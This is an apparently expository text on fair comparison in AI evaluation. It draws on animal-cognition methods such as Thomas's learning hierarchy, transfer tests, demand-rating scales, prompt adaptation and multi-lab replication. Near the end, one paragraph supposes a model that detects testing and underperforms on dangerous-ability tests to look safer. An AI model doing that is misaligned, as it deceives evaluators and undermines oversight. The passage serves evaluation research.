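Work by Mitchell and Martha Lewis shows how to check that new material is fair by testing people on it too. In one of their puzzles, the string abc becomes abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. They then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while GPT models did substantially worse. The human results suggest that the new puzzles weren't much harder, though unfamiliar symbols may be more difficult for a language model than for a person.

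Transfer tests are easy to run on models, but designing them takes imagination because each control rules out only a shortcut that the researchers thought of. Mitchell considers such creativity common in research on infants and animals but too rare in tests of AI.

### Describing what a task demands

Another approach is to describe the hardest kind of task a subject can do instead of comparing scores. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, gave up comparing how fast species learn because he thought speed always reflects eyesight, appetite and movement as well as intelligence. He thought it should be fairly easy to find conditions that suit one species, but might be impossible to make conditions equal for two. So he proposed eight levels of learning, in which an animal's place would depend on the highest level it could pass under suitable conditions. The examples in the table are simple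 illustrations.

| Level | Kind of learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Habituation | Ceasing to react to a harmless sound |
| 2 | Signal learning | Salivating at a sound that comes before food |
| 3 | Stimulus-response learning | Pressing a lever when a light comes on |
| 4 | Chaining | Carrying out several such responses in order |
| 5 | Concurrent discriminations | Remembering the correct choice in many pairs at once |
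| 6 | Class concepts | Choosing any triangle, or the odd one out |
| 7 | Conjunctive, disjunctive and conditional concepts | Choosing the odd one out if the tray is white |
| 8 | Biconditional concepts | Choosing the odd one out if, and only if, the tray is white |

A turtle that eventually passes a level gets the same credit as a dog that passes quickly, which avoids Fink's problem with slow turtles. The upper levels also include transfer tests. Thomas credited an animal with a concept only if it chose correctly among stimuli it had never seen.

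Failing level 6 of the hierarchy doesn't prove that an animal lacks the concept, because the experimenter may not have found suitable conditions yet. In 1980 Thomas knew of no conclusive evidence that any non-primate could use a concept that required comparing the choices, such as picking the odd one out. Researchers had reported success in rats, canaries and a cat, but those animals might have remembered particular stimuli. Thomas concluded that nobody had tested the ability properly, not that the animals lacked it. A ranking by highest level passed would therefore have partly reflected how carefully people had studied each species.

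Thomas called his hierarchy a first approximation and was unsure whether habituation belonged at the bottom. Using a single hierarchy also means assuming that an animal that passes one level can pass every level below it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the demands of AI tests, but on 18 scales instead of one. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. An item that asks for ten easy sums at once scores high on the amount of work but low on mathematical reasoning.

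People wrote the scoring guides, and GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and agreed on joint ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their makers intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes heavy demands on several other abilities.

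The researchers then gave the items to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would get half the items right, counting only items whose other demands are no higher than that level. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. These ability scores don't depend on which other models took the test, which is an advantage over a general factor.

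To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to predict from an item's demands whether the model would get it right. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. For comparison, they trained two other predictors on the text of the questions, one a language model and the other based on embeddings.

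| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings did best on new material, where prediction is most useful. This is some of the strongest evidence for any safeguard on this list. But the ratings worked less well for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the score was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most capable of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, which can only have become worse as models have improved.

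Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary published when the work appeared in Nature, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint reports scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, but those scores measure how well the program separates right answers from wrong ones, not how often its predictions are correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.

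A more basic limitation is that each item gets one set of ratings for all models. The ratings therefore miss the extra demand on a model whose tokenizer splits a long number in the question awkwardly, and they don't account for prompts or scaffolds. This makes demand ratings more useful for showing what a benchmark tests than for making it fair to every model. Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales are separate abilities, because six of them predicted almost as well as all 18.

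### Adapting the test to the subject

Beck raised the strings for his gibbons because their fingers couldn't pick them up from a flat surface. Most animal researchers now accept such adjustments. Goto argues that giving two species exactly the same task is impossible, so researchers should aim to vary the same things that matter to each species, even if the apparatus looks different. Experimenters easily miss what matters to an animal because they rely on their own senses. People thought males and females of many bird species looked alike until researchers modelled how birds see, including in ultraviolet.

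Two different tests may measure two different abilities. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) want to compare systems as unlike as language models and swarms of robots, so they propose testing each system in its own domain and comparing abilities instead of scores. This is sensible, but it still requires evidence that the two tests measure the same ability, and neither system can take the other's test.

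A tester can try each language model with the prompt adapted for the other and check whether the adaptation created one model's lead. Suppose model A scores 82% with its own best prompt and 75% with B's, while B scores 73% with its own and 70% with A's. A leads with either prompt and also when each model uses its own, so the adaptation did not create its lead. If each model led only with its own prompt, the order would depend on the choice of prompt.

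The ARC puzzles show how adapting a test for models can change what it measures. People see grids of coloured squares, but testers usually give models the grids as numbers, because models did much better with numbers than with pictures. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models an easier set of these puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had found. When they produced the right grid, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended idea. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, so this evidence is only suggestive. But numbers can contain patterns that colours don't, and a model that uses those patterns is solving a somewhat different puzzle.

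Adapting prompts also gives luck and effort more influence on rankings. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly searched for the best prompt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. With only 50 questions, the prompt that won most often came first only about 40% of the time, so a tester who picks a prompt this way will often pick a lucky one. *One prompt is not enough* showed that a developer can also gain places just by tuning its own prompt.

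Testers can limit both problems by trying the same number of prompts on every model, choosing each model's best prompt on one set of questions, and scoring it on another. This takes more testing than using one prompt for all models, but it is a fair way to compare them at their best. The ordinary comparison with one prompt is more useful to a buyer who will use a fixed prompt.

### Pooling studies across laboratories

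A single laboratory may have only a few chimpanzees, and its result may depend on how its staff run the test. Some researchers therefore run the same test in many places. Goto's example is ManyPrimates, an open-science consortium that standardises tasks across laboratories.

Research on human infants shows what pooling data across laboratories can achieve. In 2007, researchers showed babies a wooden shape trying to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the babies later reached for the helper. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down, babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The first team replied in 2015 that the new version had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found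 no significant preference for the helper.

Pooling data from 37 laboratories showed that the original result did not hold up in a much larger sample. Years of argument about bouncing had not shown this. But if the preference had been real and caused by the bouncing, pooling would not have revealed the flaw, because all 37 laboratories would have copied it.

This limit matters more for AI. If 37 teams run the same model with the same software, they will get nearly the same score, because they are repeating one measurement on one subject. They would learn much more if each team designed its own test of the same ability, with different questions, prompts and marking, and ran all the models on every test. Coming first on most of these tests would be much stronger evidence that a model has the ability than coming first on one.

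The nearest AI equivalents share or combine test material, but neither is an organised attempt by independent teams to check one claim about which model is better. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes a shared collection of rated items that researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton started and that others can use and extend. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks from different teams, but those teams didn't set out to measure the same thing.

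### What has no counterpart in animals

Some of the best safeguards for testing models were never available to animal researchers. To test whether a dog salivates at a sound because it signals food, an experimenter has to compare the same dog's response to another sound, since a second dog might simply salivate more. A tester can copy a model exactly, change one thing for one copy and attribute any reliable difference to that change. The tester can also reset the model after each question, so that fatigue, boredom and practice don't affect later answers.

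Researchers can retrain open models, as in the experiments that gave every model the same practice. They can also examine the calculations inside these models for signs of a shortcut. Mitchell describes this research as still in its infancy, so for now behaviour is usually the better guide. Outsiders cannot freely retrain or inspect most of the leading commercial models.

Unlike an animal, a model may have already seen a test's questions and answers, as well as a paper about the shortcut the test is supposed to catch. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test items. It then scored well on parts of HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, without improving in general. A transfer test would expose this model, but only if its questions were unpublished. Testers therefore have to keep writing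 new questions, whereas a psychologist can use the same maze for decades.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Clever Hans picked up cues from his questioner's face, and a model could pick up cues from the wording of a prompt. Systematic variation won't reveal this if every version looks like a test. Testers can make the tasks more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but they can't be sure they have removed every cue. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a model that performed below its ability would look safer than it is.

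The table includes two safeguards from earlier sections, equal training and correction for relatedness.

| Safeguard | Fault it addresses | Evidence that it works for models |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic variation | The order depends on one choice of conditions | Good for exposing unstable orders, weaker for finding the right one |
| Transfer tests and controls | Memorised answers and shortcuts | Good for individual models, little for rankings |
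| Rating task demands | One score mixes several abilities | Moderate: predicts results well on familiar tasks, less well on new benchmarks |
| Adapting the test to each model | The format suits some models better | Mixed: raises scores, but tuning and luck can change the order |
| Pooled studies | The result depends on one team's choices | Weak: shared tests exist, but few independent checks of one claim |
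| Equal training before the test | Some models have had more practice | Good for open models, seldom possible for closed ones |
| Correction for relatedness | Related models count as separate evidence | Sound in theory, but developers often keep ancestry secret |
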